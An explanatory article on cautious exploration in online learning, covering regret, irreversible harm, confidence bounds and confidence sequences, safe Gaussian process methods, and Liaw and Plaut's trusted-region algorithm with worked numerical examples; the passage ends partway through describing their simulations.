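# Cautious exploration with confidence bounds and trusted regions in online learning

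## Why exploring can do permanent damage

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn while they act. Such a system, called the learner, has no separate training period in which mistakes do no harm. Each choice brings a gain or a loss and produces data that later choices depend on. Cautious exploration is the part of the field that deals with choices whose bad results may be permanent. Its main tools are confidence bounds, which are the highest and lowest rewards that are plausible given the data, and trusted regions, which are the situations in which an experiment can do only limited harm. The standard theory mostly does without such caution, and it works very well within its assumptions.

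### Bandits and regret

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the examples of a news site choosing which headline to show and a shop choosing the price of an app; the original application was medical trials. A contextual bandit adds an input, something the learner observes before it chooses, such as a patient's history. Each round then runs as follows:

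1. The learner observes an input x.
2. It chooses an action a.
3. It receives a noisy reward for a, and no information about what any other action would have earned.

A doctor who prescribes one drug sees how the patient responds to it, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. This is why the learner has to explore. "Noisy" means that the observed reward scatters around a fixed average f(x, a), which the learner must estimate.

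The usual yardstick is regret, the reward the best choices would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Over T rounds (T is the time horizon) it is

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ f(xₜ, best action for xₜ) − f(xₜ, aₜ) ].

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example in which a sensible-looking learner can do badly on this measure. There are two treatments and no inputs. Treatment 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Treatment 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher, at 3/4. A greedy learner tries each treatment once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, treatment 2 gives 0 on its first trial, and the learner never tries it again. The learner then loses 1/4 in expected reward every round, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching about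 250 after 1,000 rounds and 2,500 after 10,000.

Theorists instead want sublinear regret, a total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret were √T after T rounds, it would total 10 over 100 rounds (0.1 per round), 100 over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 over a million (0.001 per round). The learner never stops making mistakes, but its average regret per round goes to zero.

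### Optimism under uncertainty

The greedy learner failed because it gave up on an action after a single trial. The standard fix is optimism under uncertainty, which means trying whichever action might be best. For each action, the learner computes an upper confidence bound, the highest average reward still plausible, and takes the action with the highest bound. In the example, treatment 1's bound falls towards 1/2 as its trials accumulate, while treatment 2's bound stays well above 1/2 because one failed trial is weak evidence. So the learner tries treatment 2 again.

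Suppose the learner always chooses the action with the highest upper bound, and every action's true average reward lies between its lower and upper bounds. The chosen action's upper bound is then at least as high as the best action's true average, and its own true average is no lower than its lower bound. The loss in each round therefore cannot exceed the gap between the chosen action's two bounds. Trying an action narrows its gap, so large losses can happen only a limited number of times. With A actions and T rounds, the total loss, or regret, is of order √(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can beat that order in the worst case.

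This argument assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a failed experiment loses at most 1 in exchange for information. If a single round can lose B instead, the regret guarantee grows by a factor of B, and the number of rounds needed to bring the average loss below a given target grows by B². With B = 1,000, the learner needs a million times as many rounds to make up for its early mistakes, and if B has no limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

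### Where the assumption hides

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all theory of sequential decision-making assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. In bandit problems, the assumption is that rewards, or at least their expected values, are bounded. Textbooks state this in the set-up, where it looks like a choice of units. It is little more than that when the learner is choosing headlines or app prices, but in surgery it is a substantive claim that no error is beyond recovery.

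When actions affect what happens next, one bad action can lower the reward of every later round, so bounded rewards are not enough to limit the harm. The usual model for this case is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Theorists add an assumption to limit the harm. Some assume that the environment resets at the end of each "episode", which confines the harm from an error to the rest of that episode. Others assume that the learner can reach every state from every other state. UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, relies on the second assumption. According to *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), its regret is of order DS√(AT), where S is the number of states and D is the diameter, roughly the expected time the slowest journey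 between two states takes by the best route. Because the bound is proportional to D, the guarantee weakens as the way back from some state gets longer. If there is no way back, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Recent work still relies on these assumptions. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) tabulates regret guarantees for MDPs in which an adversary may set the losses. The earlier results in the table all rely on resets or on environments the learner can move around in freely. The table lists no earlier results for a learner that gets no resets and does not know the transition probabilities. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a simple example in which no online learning policy can succeed without some assumption of this kind. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008)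 describes the environments learners need as ones that "forgive".

The assumption can also be built into the measure of success. One common measure compares the learner with the best policy available from its current situation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) remarks that an agent caught in a trap is acting optimally under this measure, since nothing it could do there would be any better. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that an agent can even meet one such standard by steering into traps. In favor of the forgiving measure, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of ideal learning agents, calls it fairer to count a fatal first step as one wrong decision, because the agent had too little information to decide correctly. That seems a reasonable way to grade agents,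 but it is close to useless for predicting damage.

A learner with sublinear regret can still cause many fatal accidents. Suppose a fatal accident has a reward of 0, an uneventful trip has a reward of 1, and the best policy never crashes. A learner can meet the definition of sublinear regret and still have a regret of 100 over 10,000 trips, which means 100 fatal accidents. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead ask for subconstant regret, which means that the total regret, not only the average, goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

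Some exploration can be done safely in a laboratory or simulator, where the system can be reset after a mistake, but a simulator cannot cover the cases nobody thought to simulate. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the option of exploring in such settings but argue that a sufficiently general system will still meet new situations after deployment, and that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

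### Three pictures of irreversible harm

A theory that does not assume recoverability has to model irreversible harm. Researchers do this in three main ways, and the choice affects what a guarantee means.

One way to model permanent damage is to remove the lower bound on rewards. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner either commits, which means taking the risky action, or abstains, which earns exactly 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, so a single reward of −1,000,000 cancels a million perfect rounds. The model limits gains but not losses because one action can be catastrophic but rarely brings unlimited benefit. Since harm and benefit are measured on the same scale, a learner with low regret must also have avoided disaster.

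Another way to model irreversible harm is to set a threshold that the learner must never cross. The learner maximises reward while satisfying a separate constraint, such as keeping a dose below a toxic level or keeping earnings above those of an existing policy. The constraint can concern a quantity unrelated to reward. This model captures irreversible harm only if the permitted number of violations is zero or close to it, because a constraint that only has to hold on average still allows harmful violations. Safety and regret are separate results in this model, so a paper can prove one without the other.

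The last way to model permanent damage is as a trap state, where the reward in any one round may be ordinary and the harm comes from how long it lasts. A robot at the bottom of a stairwell loses at most 1 per round, but it does so in every remaining round, so one step can lead to a total loss of nearly T. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes optimistic exploration as vulnerable to traps. An optimistic learner seeks out anything that could still be excellent, as far as it knows, and this includes traps it has not yet tried.

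### The Heaven or Hell problem

In all three pictures, the learner has to find out which actions are ruinous without taking them. The "Heaven or Hell" problem reduces this to two actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with states, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no information about which is which. Liaw and Plaut get the same effect without states, in a bandit with unbounded rewards, by giving one action unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward.

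*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a short proof that no learner can succeed in every possible world. The proof uses two worlds in which the first action determines the reward for every round, and later actions make no difference. In world 1, action 1 brings a reward of 1 per round and action 2 brings 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. The learner has seen nothing before its first choice, so it must make the same choice in both worlds. Whichever action it takes, in one of the worlds it earns 0 over T rounds when the other action would have earned T.

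Choosing at random does not help the learner. If it picks action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in world 1 and pT in world 2. These add up to T, so for any p, expected regret in at least one world is T/2 or more, which is linear in T. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected loss in the worse world is at least 5,000.

In an ordinary bandit with the same payoffs, the learner can choose again each round. If it picks the wrong action first, it sees a 0, switches, and finishes with a regret of 1. Heaven or Hell has the same amount of uncertainty, and a single trial also removes all of it, but by then the learner has no choices left to make.

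Pessimism does not solve the problem by itself either. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that ranks actions by their worst-case expected value. In Heaven or Hell, both actions have the same worst case, so this ranking produces a tie. A cautious rule helps only if the agent can identify some option as safer. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments.

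So the learner must know something before it starts. Knowing the exact safety constraint would be enough, but then there would be little left to learn about safety. The more interesting work makes do with less:

- **Similar cases have similar results.** If reward can change only so much per unit of distance between inputs (a Lipschitz condition), then one observed result carries information about neighbouring cases the learner has never tried.
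- **A known safe start.** A few actions or situations that the designers already know to be safe give the learner somewhere to collect its first results.
- **A safe default.** An action known to be harmless, such as stopping or doing nothing, lets the learner turn down a case it cannot judge.
- **A mentor.** A person or trusted system can show the learner what to do in a case without the learner having to find out by trial.

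Most methods need more than one of these. Similarity helps only when the learner has a first result to extend, and a learner that takes the safe default in every round learns nothing about the risky action. Liaw and Plaut combine the first three by assuming that the reward for committing is Lipschitz, that committing is beneficial at one familiar input, and that abstaining always earns 0. Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor but no prior knowledge of the environment, and assume that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to similar states.

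## How noisy rewards become a verdict of harmful or safe

A learner that can abstain must decide when to do so using only noisy rewards. Suppose it has taken a risky action ten times in the same situation and earned −0.3 on average, where abstaining earns 0. The action may be harmful, or it may be beneficial and have produced low rewards by chance. The learner computes confidence bounds from its rewards and applies a rule to them to decide whether to act or abstain.

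### From an average to a confidence bound

The calculation needs an assumption about how extreme the noise can be. The usual one is that the noise is subgaussian. Noise Z with average 0 is subgaussian with noise level s if

E[exp(θZ)] ≤ exp(s²θ²/2) for every number θ,

where E stands for the expected value. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation s meets this condition with equality, so roughly speaking the condition admits noise whose extremes are no more likely than a normal distribution's. Noise confined to an interval of width w also qualifies, with s = w/2. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, call the assumption mild, and it is standard in the field.

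This assumption about noise is stronger than it looks when safety is at stake. Suppose an action has a 99.9% chance of earning 1 and a 0.1% chance of earning −10,000. Its true average is about −9, yet a learner that tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only 1s. If the designers have set s = 1, the learner will then conclude that the action is safe. The correct s for this action is in the thousands, which makes 100 good results very weak evidence of safety. Standard bounds also assume that s is the same everywhere. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends them to more general noise.

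For a given s, lecture notes from the University of Washington use the Chernoff technique to bound the probability that the average of the learner's k independent rewards from one case exceeds the true average by more than ε.

1. The average error exceeds ε exactly when exp(θ × the sum of the errors) exceeds exp(θkε), for any positive θ.
2. A quantity that is never negative exceeds a given level with probability at most its expected value divided by that level (Markov's inequality).
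3. The errors are independent, so the expected value is a product of k factors, each at most exp(s²θ²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(ks²θ²/2 − θkε).
4. Choosing θ = ε/s² makes this as small as possible and gives exp(−kε²/(2s²)).

Errors in the other direction are equally unlikely, which doubles the total. Setting the total equal to a chosen failure probability d and solving for ε gives the half-width of the confidence interval:

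half-width = √(2s² ln(2/d) / k).

The upper confidence bound is the observed average plus the half-width, and the lower bound is the average minus the half-width. With s = 1 and d = 0.05, ten observations give a half-width of 0.86. An observed average of −0.3 is then compatible with a true mean anywhere from −1.16 to 0.56. If the average stays at −0.3, the upper bound drops below 0 at the 82nd observation, and the learner can certify the case as harmful.

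The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would need only 43 observations. But it relies on the central limit theorem, which for most kinds of noise is only an approximation at any finite number of observations. A learner that needs only the upper bound can validly replace ln(2/d) with ln(1/d), as a bandit course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison does. This reduces the number of observations needed from 82 to 67.

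Lowering d from 0.05 to one in a million makes the verdict much more certain but raises the requirement only from 82 observations to 323, because the requirement depends on d through a logarithm. Cases close to the line need far more data. With d at 0.05 and an average of −0.03 instead of −0.3, the learner needs about 8,200 observations, a hundred times as many.

### Why repeated checks need a wider bound

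The figure 82 is right for a learner that decides in advance to check once, after the 82nd reward. A learner that checks after every reward and acts on the first verdict has many chances to be misled. Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted checks of accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the same problem in simulated surveys where every true effect is zero: checking after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, pushed the error rate of ordinary tests far above the nominal 5%. If the checking never ends and the interval stays at a fixed number of standard errors, a learner will eventually certify harm in a case whose true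 average is exactly 0.

If a learner that can abstain wrongly certifies a case as harmful, the mistake tends to be permanent. The learner stops acting in that case, so it collects no further rewards there that could correct the error.

The simplest correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose the learner will look at most N times. If it allows each look a failure probability of d/N, the chance that any look fails is at most N × d/N = d. Putting d/N in place of d in the half-width gives

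half-width = √(2s² ln(2N/d) / k).

With N = 1,000 looks, the learner in the example needs 236 observations to certify harm instead of 82. With a million looks, it needs 389. The same method can cover M cases at once, with N looks each, if the logarithm becomes ln(2MN/d).

Another complication is that the number of observations in a group of similar inputs is random, because earlier rewards affect what the learner does. Liaw and Plaut cover every possible number by allowing each group a failure probability of 1/T⁴ per number, where T is the time horizon. There are at most T such numbers and at most T² combinations of group and round, so the total failure probability is at most T × T² / T⁴ = 1/T.

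The union bound is stricter than necessary when the looks share data. The averages after 200 and 201 rewards are nearly equal, so their confidence bounds tend to fail together. In McPherson's example of ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% per look kept the overall error rate at 5%, while the union bound would have required 0.5%.

Confidence sequences exploit this overlap. An ordinary 95% interval contains the truth with probability 95% at each time taken separately. In a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that *all* the intervals contain the truth is at least 95%. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) puts it, the words "for all t" have moved inside the probability statement. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula for s = 1 that is valid for unlimited looks:

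half-width = 1.7 √((ln ln(2k) + 0.72 ln(10.4/d)) / k).

In the running example, this certifies harm after 181 observations, sooner than the union bound for 1,000 looks, and it needs no limit on the number of looks. Howard and colleagues report that a numerically computed version is at most twice as wide as the textbook interval across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

### Carrying evidence to untried cases

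These methods don't help with a case the learner has never tried, because there is no average to put a bound around. As Slivkins points out, a union bound also can't cover every possible case when there are infinitely many. The learner therefore has to assume that similar cases have similar rewards.

Under the Lipschitz rule, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′), where f is the true average reward and L is its Lipschitz constant. A lower bound at x therefore gives a lower bound at x′ that is smaller by L times the distance, and an upper bound at x gives one that is larger by the same amount. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) pictures this as a cone that opens out from each known value. With L = 2 and a lower bound of 0.5 at x, every case within 0.25 of x has an average reward of at least 0. If several tried cases are nearby, the learner can use whichever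 gives the tightest bound.

This step adds no new chance of error. If the bounds at the tried cases are correct and L is large enough, the bounds at all the untried cases are correct too, however many there are. But a correct lower bound at x cannot exceed f(x), so with a safety threshold of 0, data at x can show other cases to be safe only up to a distance of f(x)/L, no matter how much data is collected there.

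**The Gaussian process rule.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before it has data, the learner models the reward at every point as normally distributed with mean 0. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the rewards at two points. A common choice is exp(−distance²/(2l²)), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length l. After t observed rewards y, the updated model (the "posterior") has this mean and variance at a point x:

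μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here kₜ(x) lists the covariances between x and each tried point, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the tried points, λ is the assumed noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. The variance starts at k(x, x) and shrinks according to how informative the tried points are about x. The rewards y do not appear in the variance formula, so with the kernel held fixed, an unexpectedly low reward lowers the mean but does not increase the variance.

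The confidence bounds are μₜ(x) ± β σₜ(x), where β is a multiplier. The table shows them after one observed reward of 4, with l = 1, λ = 1 and, for illustration, β = 2.

| Distance from the tried point | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 3.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.90 | −0.59 | 3.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 2.02 |

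With a safety threshold of 0, the observation is enough to classify points up to a distance of 0.5 as safe, but not those at a distance of 1. At a distance of 3, it has almost no effect on the model's estimate.

If the Gaussian model is true, bounds with a multiplier of 2 contain the true reward at a single point chosen in advance about 95% of the time, and bounds with a multiplier of 3 do so about 99.7% of the time. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress that safe exploration requires the bounds to hold at all points and all times together, and for a fixed, unknown reward function rather than one drawn at random from the model.

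If the set of actions is finite and the function is a random draw, a union bound is enough to set the multiplier β. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses β = √(2 ln(2|D|t²π²/(6d))), where |D| is the number of actions, t is the round and d is the allowed failure probability. The factor t²π²/6 spreads the failure probability over infinitely many rounds, because the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. For 100 actions and d = 0.05, β is 4.2 in round 1 and 6.7 in round 1,000.

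For a fixed function, and possibly infinitely many points, the usual choice comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan:

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/d))).

R is the subgaussian noise level, written s above. B is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. The information gain γ is the most the learner could have learned about the function from the same number of observations, placed as well as possible. With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 10 and d = 0.05, the multiplier is 7.3, and the single observation in the table would no longer be enough to certify even the point that was tried.

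*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses an earlier, looser formula, which gives a far larger multiplier of about 1,150 for the same values after 100 rounds. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version that replaces the worst-case γ with a quantity computed from the points tried. All these formulas for a fixed function need B, which designers rarely know. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that most applications set the multiplier to 2 or 3.

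Extrapolating with a Lipschitz constant allows the function to fall without limit as the distance grows. The Gaussian process bound instead assumes a worst possible loss, because a function with RKHS norm at most B, under a kernel that never exceeds 1, always stays between −B and B. Textbook bandit theory makes a similar assumption when it bounds rewards.

### Two rules for acting on the bounds

Once every case has an upper and a lower bound, the learner needs a rule for deciding whether to act. The literature uses two, called here the permissive rule and the strict rule. Under the permissive rule, the learner acts unless it has certified harm. Under the strict rule, it acts only when it has certified safety. The comparison below assumes that abstaining is worth 0 and the safety threshold is 0.

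| Position of the bounds | Permissive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 0: certified harmful | Abstain | Abstain |
| Lower bound below 0, upper bound at or above 0: undecided | Act | Abstain |
| Lower bound at or above 0: certified safe | Act | Act |

The rules disagree only in the undecided zone, but at the start that zone contains almost everything.

Liaw and Plaut use the permissive rule, adding a Lipschitz term to the upper bound to allow for differences between the inputs they group together. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) also uses the permissive rule, for problems like drug trials, where each treatment has an unknown benefit and an unknown risk. Its learner chooses, from the treatments that are still plausibly safe, the one that might have the greatest benefit. It drops an unsafe treatment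 after on the order of ln(T)/gap² trials, where the gap is the amount by which the treatment's risk exceeds the tolerated level. Chen and colleagues accept the early violations because they think finding an effective drug justifies giving a few patients somewhat more nausea than intended.

Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm uses the strict rule with Lipschitz extrapolation from cases already known to be safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule directly to the Gaussian process lower bound, so it needs no Lipschitz constant. Recent work still uses the strict rule, for example *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026).

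The strict rule errs by rejecting safe actions. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) explains that this is worst early on, because an action qualifies only if it is safe under every hypothesis consistent with the data, and at first there are a great many such hypotheses. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, object that existing strict methods need strong assumptions and perform poorly.

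In the running example, a learner under the permissive rule keeps acting until it has certified harm. If it has allowed for 1,000 looks and the true average reward is −0.3, it takes 236 harmful actions and loses about 71 in total. A learner under the strict rule never acts in this case, so it sees none of those rewards and can learn only from neighbours.

Suppose L = 1 and the nearest case the learner can try is at a distance of 0.5 from the harmful case and has a true average reward of 0.2. Even with unlimited data there, the learner can conclude only that the harmful case's average reward is between −0.3 and 0.7. It correctly abstains but never finds out that this was right. If the untried case's average had instead been +0.3, the learner would have had the same evidence, kept abstaining, and lost 0.3 in reward every time the case came up.

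With Lipschitz extrapolation alone, a learner under the strict rule can never certify any case as harmful while its bounds are correct. It acts only where the true reward is at least 0, so the upper bound it extends from there to other cases cannot fall below 0. A Gaussian process can sometimes certify harm, because its mean can continue a downward trend into untried cases.

The strict rule can therefore lose a limited gain in every round, possibly forever. The permissive rule's loss depends on how bad the case is. The next table uses the bound for 1,000 looks with s = 1 and d = 0.05, and assumes that the observed average equals the true average.

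| True average reward | Actions before the learner certifies harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | More than 1,000 | 100 over 1,000 rounds |
| −0.3 | 236 | 71 |
| −3 | 3 | 9 |
| −30 | 1 | 30 |
| −1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Moderate harm does surprisingly little damage in total, because three trials are enough to identify a case with an average reward of −3 as harmful. Slight harm is hard to detect but does little damage per round. The most severe harm, at the bottom of the table, is the problem, because the one trial needed to certify it is also enough to do the damage. A better confidence bound would not help, because the learner has no data from the case before the first trial. Its upper bound there is below 0 only if data from a neighbouring case has already lowered it.

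The permissive rule is therefore tolerable only where something other than the confidence bound limits the worst loss. The Lipschitz condition can limit it near a case known to be beneficial. If L = 2, the average loss is at most 10 for any case within a distance of 5 of the beneficial one. Liaw and Plaut apply the permissive rule only inside a trusted region of this kind.

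## Learning inside a trusted region and abstaining outside it

Liaw and Plaut's trusted region consists of the inputs close to one that the learner's designers know to be good. The learner experiments on these inputs and abstains on all others. The region's size is fixed, unlike that of a "trust region" in mathematical optimization, which grows or shrinks with the accuracy of a model's predictions.

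### The model

In each round, the learner observes an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and either commits, which means running an existing task policy, or abstains. Suppose a company has used data from adult patients to build a program that recommends doses of a drug. Each input describes a patient. The learner commits by giving the recommended dose and abstains by leaving the patient on the usual treatment. It learns only which patients to use the program's recommendations for, and cannot improve the recommendations themselves.

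Abstaining earns 0, and committing earns an average reward f(x) of at most 1, with no lower limit, which the learner observes with subgaussian noise. The model makes three further assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not know.
- The function f is Lipschitz with constant L.
- At the origin, the input whose n numbers are all 0, f is positive. The origin stands for the kind of case the policy is known to handle well.

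The learner also needs to know L, the noise level s and the time horizon T. If T is unknown, the standard trick is to assume a short horizon and restart with one twice as long whenever it runs out, but there is no similarly easy fix when L or s is unknown.

Because f is positive at the origin, the Lipschitz condition means the average loss at distance d is less than L × d. This bound grows with distance, while the possible gain is at most 1 everywhere, so experiments become less favorable farther from the origin. The model therefore uses distance from the origin to measure how out-of-distribution an input is. A distant input may still be harmless. The dosing program might work well for children, for example, but the learner can find out only by trying it on them.

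Abstaining teaches the learner nothing, so to find out about an input it has to commit there or somewhere nearby.

Because the method depends on distances between cases, how designers turn a case into numbers is a safety decision. Plaut and colleagues, whose learner can ask a mentor, make a related assumption that copying in one state what the mentor would do in another changes the result by at most L times the distance between the states. They note that this may fail if risk jumps for any spot wider than 3 mm and the input records size as one number, because spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm are then close neighbours with very different risks. The same jump would break the Lipschitz assumption here. The single origin is also a simplification, since a dosing program built on data from two very different groups of patients has no single most familiar patient.

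### The algorithm

Before the first round, the learner draws a ball of radius m(T) = ln T around the origin. It divides the input space into cubes, called bins, with sides of length w(T) = T^(−1/(n+2)), and keeps every bin that touches the ball. These bins make up the trusted region, which extends slightly beyond the ball. For each bin, the learner stores the number of times k it has committed there and the running mean of the rewards it received.

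Liaw and Plaut divide the decision in each round into three cases:

1. If the input lies outside the trusted region, the learner abstains.
2. If the input lies in a bin that the learner has certified harmful, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it commits, observes the reward and updates the bin's count and running mean.

The learner certifies a bin as harmful when

running mean + γ(k) + L√n w < 0,

where γ(k) is the confidence radius after k commits:

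γ(k) = √(2(s² + nL²w²) ln(2T⁴) / k).

The paper leaves the constant in front of the bracket open; the 2 comes from the standard Chernoff argument.

The longest distance inside a bin is its diagonal, √n w, so two inputs in the same bin can differ in average reward by at most L√n w. This variation adds to the scatter of the observed rewards, so the confidence radius includes its square alongside s². The running mean estimates only the bin's average, and a particular input may be better than that average. The certification test adds L√n w to account for this, so if the bounds hold, committing is harmful at every input in a certified bin.

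The proof depends on the learner treating all inputs in a bin alike. Because it commits on whichever input arrives, the rewards it collects from one bin behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the usual bounds apply. If it committed only on the more promising inputs, the running mean would overestimate the bin's average.

Certification is permanent, because the learner collects no more rewards in a certified bin.

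The inputs in a narrow bin are more alike, but each bin receives fewer of them, so the learner takes longer to judge it. The chosen bin width balances these two effects as T grows.

### Where the caution lies

Inside the trusted region, the learner acts optimistically. It commits on the first input that lands in a bin, because a bin with no commits has no running mean and so no evidence against committing. After that it follows the permissive rule, which is almost the same as the optimism of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Such an algorithm takes the action with the higher upper bound, and since the value of abstaining is known to be 0, it commits whenever the upper bound on committing is above 0.

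The learner's caution comes entirely from the ball, which limits the possible loss from a first trial. Without the ball, the learner would commit once in every bin it encountered, however remote.

Rewards never change the ball, so the learner abstains just outside the edge even after a thousand good results just inside it. It also still tries every bin further out in the ball that inputs reach, even after terrible results close to the origin. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that certifying a bin as beneficial could justify extending the region around it, as methods with growing safe sets do, but they leave this out to keep their algorithm simple.

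The radius ln T grows slowly, from 6.9 for a horizon of 1,000 rounds to 13.1 for 500,000 and 20 for 500 million. It grows with the horizon because a longer run can absorb a larger mistake. A learner with a longer planned run therefore takes larger risks from the first round on.

The formula for the radius does not contain L, so a ball that is safe in one problem can be dangerous in another. With L = 1 and T = 500,000, one commit inside the region loses at most about 13 on average, a tiny fraction of the possible total reward of 500,000. With L = 100, one commit can lose about 1,300, and one-dimensional inputs then give about 2,080 bins. If the reward fell as steeply as L allows and inputs reached every bin, trying each bin once would lose about 1.4 million, nearly three times the possible total reward. The guarantee still holds in that problem, but it is useful only for much longer horizons.

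Units matter for the same reason. A ball of radius 13.1 covers far more cases if the inputs are in metres than in centimetres. The region can be trusted only if its radius is chosen well. The algorithm accepts other choices of m(T), and a designer who knows L could choose the radius based on the largest tolerable loss.

### A worked case

The figures below come from putting T = 500,000, n = 1, L = 1 and s = 1 into Liaw and Plaut's formulas, with the constant c in the confidence radius set to 1/2. Liaw and Plaut do not give a numerical example themselves.

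The trusted region has radius ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1, so it runs from about −13.1 to 13.1. The bin width is 500,000^(−1/3) ≈ 0.0126, which gives about 2,080 bins. If the inputs are evenly spread, each bin receives about 240. The confidence radius after k commits is about 10.3/√k, which is 10.3 after one commit, 1.03 after 100, and 0.33 after 1,000.

The paper proves that, as long as the confidence bounds hold, the learner certifies a bin with average reward μ once

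k > 8(s² + nL²w²) ln(2T⁴) / (μ + L√n w)²,

provided that μ is below −L√n w. This condition allows for the most misleading running mean that the bounds permit. If the running mean happens to equal the true average, a quarter as many commits are enough. The table gives both numbers, and the loss when the learner needs the larger one.

| Average reward in the bin | Commits that guarantee certification | Commits if the running mean is exact | Loss at the guaranteed number |
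|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 55,700 | about 13,900 | about 5,600 |
| −0.3 | about 5,150 | about 1,290 | about 1,550 |
| −1 | about 440 | 110 | about 440 |
| −3 | 48 | 12 | 144 |
| −10 | 5 | 2 | 50 |

The learner loses little reward in detecting severe harm here because the ball excludes the most severe cases, so no average reward in the region can be below about −13. In a bin with an average of −0.1, the learner will never receive the tens of thousands of inputs it needs to detect the harm, so it keeps committing there until the end of the run, though it loses little reward by doing so.

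At an average of −0.3, the learner needs about 1,290 observations to judge, compared with 236 for one that allows for only 1,000 looks. Most of the difference comes from the term ln(2T⁴), which is 53 here and results from the union bound over bins and rounds.

The algorithm also wastes evidence, because it estimates each bin's reward only from that bin's own data. Suppose the reward is 1 − |x|, where |x| is the distance from the origin, so that it is −4 at x = 5. After 27 commits in the bin containing that point, which lose about 108 in total, the upper bound for inputs there would be about −2, assuming an accurate running mean. Since L = 1, every input within a distance of 2 must then have a negative reward too. Data from this one bin would therefore be enough to rule out committing in more than 300 neighbouring bins. The algorithm instead tests each of them separately, which takes roughly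 3,000 commits and loses about 10,000. Liaw and Plaut say future work could improve this.

### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs and horizons of up to 500,000 rounds. They tested four cases, pairing each of two input distributions with each of two reward functions. The noise was normal with variance 1, and they ran every method ten times with different random seeds.

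One input distribution was Gaussian (normal) with mean 0 and variance 5. The other was a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, which has a similar peak but tails so heavy that it has no mean. The chance of a Cauchy input further out than some large distance d is about 0.64/d. In 500,000 draws, the most extreme Gaussian input typically lies about 11 from the origin, while there is a 96% chance that at least one Cauchy input lies more than 100,000 from it.

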